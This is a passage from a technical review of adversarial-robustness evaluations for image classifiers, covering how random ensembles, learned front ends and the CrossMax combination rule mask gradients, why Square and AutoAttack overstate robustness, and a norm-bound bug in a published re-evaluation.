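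| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 0% | 88% |
| APGD and FAB | not run | 75% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from the loss values | 3% | 5% |
| Square | 1% | 1% |
| PGD that bypasses the front end's gradient | not run | 0% |

Nothing in the front end's design suggests masking. It has no rounding step, and it includes a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients through a larger model and found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10–30% of the values were small. The model would therefore have passed a check for vanishing gradients, yet following its gradients rarely led to an error. Perhaps, because the front end was trained against PGD while changing the image so little, misleading PGD was easier to learn than removing the classifier's weaknesses.

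For a single model, the table still contains a clear warning sign, because Square lowers accuracy far more than PGD while using less information. Drawing a member at random removes most of that warning sign. An ensemble of three ResNet-18 models with front ends kept 89% accuracy under PGD and 74% under Square.

### Why the random draw defeated Square

The 90.8% ensemble used classifiers that had already had adversarial training with a bound of 2/255. Its results differ from those of a single model of the same kind mainly in one row:

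| | Single model | Random draw from three |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After Square as well | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

AutoAttack's version for randomised models uses only gradient attacks, and averaging several misleading gradients usually gives another misleading one. Boytsov and colleagues therefore added Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, and the 90.8% score includes it.

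Square failed even when the members had no front ends, so the random draw alone was evidently enough to defeat it. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of a random draw from three plain ResNet-18 networks to 2%, while Square left it at 76%. Boytsov and colleagues don't trace the cause, but it may be Square's acceptance rule. The attack keeps a new square if the resulting margin is lower than the lowest recorded so far, and with a random ensemble the two margins may come from different members.

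Suppose the members' margins are 2, 4 and 6, and each square changes them by about 0.1. If the attack starts with a margin of 6, it will accept even a square that raises the margins as soon as it draws one of the other members. Once it has recorded a margin near 2, it will reject every square, even a helpful one, unless it draws the first member again. About two thirds of the remaining queries are then wasted, and the rest test squares against the first member only. Averaging each score over several draws, as Croce and Hein did in their 2020 tests of randomised models, would make the comparison fairer.

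The ImageNet results are an exception. Square lowered accuracy to 2% for both a single plain ResNet-18 and a random draw from three members, and the scores for the other plain networks were also nearly the same with and without the draw. The three members may have been copies of the same pretrained network, in which case the draw would change nothing.

Attacking one member, without attacking the ensemble itself, would have shown that the 90.8% figure was too high. If the ensemble's members are as weak as the single model in the table, Square can fool any one of them on 59% of images. The ensemble draws that member a third of the time, so it must be wrong at least $59\%/3\approx20\%$ of the time, and its robust accuracy can't exceed about 80%. The adaptive attack on a single model lowers this limit to about 72%.

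### Going around the front end

The adaptive attack relies on the front end's output being almost identical to its input, so an attacker can ignore the front end when computing an adversarial example and then test the example on the complete ensemble. Boytsov and colleagues did this both by replacing the gradient in PGD with the classifier's own and by using APGD to compute examples on the classifier, which they then transferred to the ensemble.

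Random ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers had almost no real robustness. Across five architectures on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60–74% under the combination of APGD and Square, and 1–6% under PGD with the replaced gradient. The highest of the AutoAttack scores was above the best leaderboard entry at the time, which had 71.1%. Ensembles of adversarially trained classifiers kept some accuracy:

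| Bound in the classifiers' training | No attack | AutoAttack with Square | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks the three ensembles in the wrong order. Its scores mostly follow accuracy on unaltered images, so someone choosing an ensemble by AutoAttack score would have picked the weakest one. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a 99% confidence interval of two to five points, which is too narrow to explain the reversal.

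Randomness alone doesn't make AutoAttack unreliable. Boytsov and colleagues also tested an ensemble that picked at random among three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. For networks trained at 2/255, ordinary PGD left the ensemble with 64% accuracy, while PGD on each member separately left an average of 30%. Because the members' gradients were sound, AutoAttack could average them and reduce the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

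Evaluators can also create a random ensemble by accident. Many networks contain dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and a model left in training mode keeps doing this during testing. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss.

### An ensemble made from one network's layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence that uses randomness and an unusual rule for combining the members' outputs. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and scales them back up. It shifts each copy by up to three pixels, adds noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour. One network receives all four copies at once. The ensemble's members are small linear classifiers, each of which predicts the class from a different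 layer of this network.

The case for using layers as ensemble members came from single-member attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one layer's classifier at a time in an ordinary ResNet-152 with a bound of 8/255. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but attacks on early layers hardly affected middle and late ones, and attacks on late layers hardly affected early ones. As with the pairs of networks discussed earlier, low transfer between members didn't make the ensemble robust. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the layers' logits and attacked the average, the ensemble lost its robust accuracy at a bound of about 3/255.

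They therefore replaced the average with a rule called CrossMax. For member $i$ and class $c$ it computes

$$a_{i,c}=z_{i,c}-\max_k z_{i,k},\qquad b_{i,c}=a_{i,c}-\max_j a_{j,c},$$

and the score of class $c$ is the median of $b_{1,c},\dots,b_{n,c}$, or the third-highest value when the members are layers. The first subtraction gives each member's favourite class a value of zero, so a member can't win by producing huge logits. The second is meant to stop a class from winning because of one unusually supportive member. In the earlier example with margins of 2, 2 and −10, averaging the logits gives the wrong answer, but CrossMax gives the right one.

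The largest version combined three self-ensembles, each built from the layers of a ResNet-152. Without adversarial training, it had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the randomised version of AutoAttack. With light adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%. At the time, the best leaderboard entries had 73.71% and 42.67%.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so sampling error alone could move the 72% by about eight points either way. The results table also lists lower accuracies after AutoAttack's last attack, 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The headline figures appear to come from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise. If so, many of the CIFAR-100 examples that AutoAttack counted as successes were misclassified only under the noise drawn for that check.

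### How the noise and CrossMax mislead an attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that both the randomness and the combination rule masked the gradients. Two of those colleagues, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study that broke ADP and EMPIR.

In the fine-tuning experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, more than six times the attack's bound of 8/255. The random shifts also interfere with the attack, because a fine pattern computed for one position may not line up with the network's input after the next shift. Averaging over random draws helps with both problems, but it doesn't correct a bad gradient from CrossMax.

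CrossMax can push an attack in exactly the wrong direction. Take three members and two classes, with the median as the final step. While all the members are right, the true class's score is exactly zero, and the ensemble's margin works out as

$$\text{median}(m_1,m_2,m_3)-\min(m_1,m_2,m_3).$$

To lower this margin, a gradient attack tries to *raise* the margin of the weakest member, the one closest to making a mistake. Suppose the margins are $1+20a$, $2+14a$ and 5, and the attacker can change $a$ by up to 0.15:

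| Change $a$ | Members' margins | CrossMax margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | −2, −0.1, 5 | −0.1 |
| −0.05 | 0, 1.3, 5 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 |
| +0.15 | 4, 4.1, 5 | 0.1 |

From the original image, the gradient leads to $a=+0.15$, where the first two members are more certain of the right answer and the ensemble is still correct. The error is at negative $a$, past a point where the ensemble's margin is higher than at the start. An attack on the average of the three margins reaches $a=-0.15$, where the average is still positive, at 0.97, but CrossMax gives the wrong answer. As with voting, the attacker should compute the attack on a smoother combination and score it on the real one. A random start would also find the error in this example about a third of the time, but it may succeed less often in an attack on thousands of pixels and dozens of layers.

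Using the third-highest score instead of the median has a similar effect. Once three layers rank the true class first, a rival class trails it by the gap between the rival's highest and third-highest layer scores. Following the gradient then lowers the rival's highest score, which undoes part of the attack's progress.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked CrossMax for gradient masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced CrossMax's final step with a mean, and accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. When they also removed both subtractions, leaving a plain mean, accuracy was 40.62%. Because robustness didn't collapse, they considered accidental masking unlikely. But they attacked each variant through its own gradients, and all the variants kept the random input. A more informative test would have computed adversarial examples on the plain mean and measured CrossMax's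 accuracy on them.

They also reported that attacks on the model produced recognizable pictures, such as a pear turning into two apples, and proposed that models with this property are generally robust. The re-evaluation gives a reason to doubt that. Recognizable changes show that the gradients contain some information about what the classes look like, but a model with such gradients can still have adversarial examples that a standard attack misses.

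### The re-evaluation and its norm-bound error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues used known adaptive techniques against the defence and ran PGD in rounds, each refining the result of the last. At a bound of 8/255, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is below the 72% claimed for CIFAR-10 because they tested a simpler model based on public demonstration code.

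These are corrected results. The first version, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero, partly because a bug allowed changes of up to 20 times the bound. Fort (2025) explains the bug in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Within each round, PGD kept every pixel within 8/255 of the round's starting image. But from the second round on, the code measured this distance from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel that began at 100 could reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third.

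When Fort reran the code, the largest change grew almost exactly in this way:

| Round | Largest pixel change, on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 30.5 |

One published example had a change of 83 out of 255, and the default 20 rounds allowed up to 160. A change of 160 is 0.63 on the 0–1 scale, which is more than the 0.5 an attacker needs to turn every image into the same grey. Later rounds may start from earlier results, but each must still clip its result to the allowed distance from the original image.

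Most of the faults in published evaluations make an attack too weak, so the measured accuracy is too high but remains a valid upper bound. An attack that exceeds the norm bound can report less than the true robust accuracy, and the number no longer bounds anything. To catch this, the evaluator can save the attacked images and use a separate script, which shares no code with the attack, to check that

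$$\max_k\|A(x_k)-x_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $x_k$ is the original test image. The script should allow only for rounding error. In this case it would have failed at the second round.

Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack, and Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged it within days. The correction raised the defence's measured accuracy to 11% and 14%, but most of the original finding still holds because both figures are far below the accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

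Fort argues that a stronger version of the defence does better. He measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and an adaptive attack that respected the bound. He calls the figure preliminary and doesn't give the number of images, steps or restarts. Even if the figure holds up, it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count as errors. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked picture of a house that the model called a road, and one of a sea that it called a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If a change within the bound alters what a picture shows, the model isn't wrong to change its answer. But two selected images and a restricted choice of labels are little evidence of how often this happens. Such changes are also unlikely to explain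 most of the drop to 11% on CIFAR-10, where the best adversarially trained network kept over 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound. If changes of 8/255 often turned one object into another, that network should have lost far more accuracy too. The objection is stronger for CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include many that are hard to tell apart in a picture 32 pixels wide.
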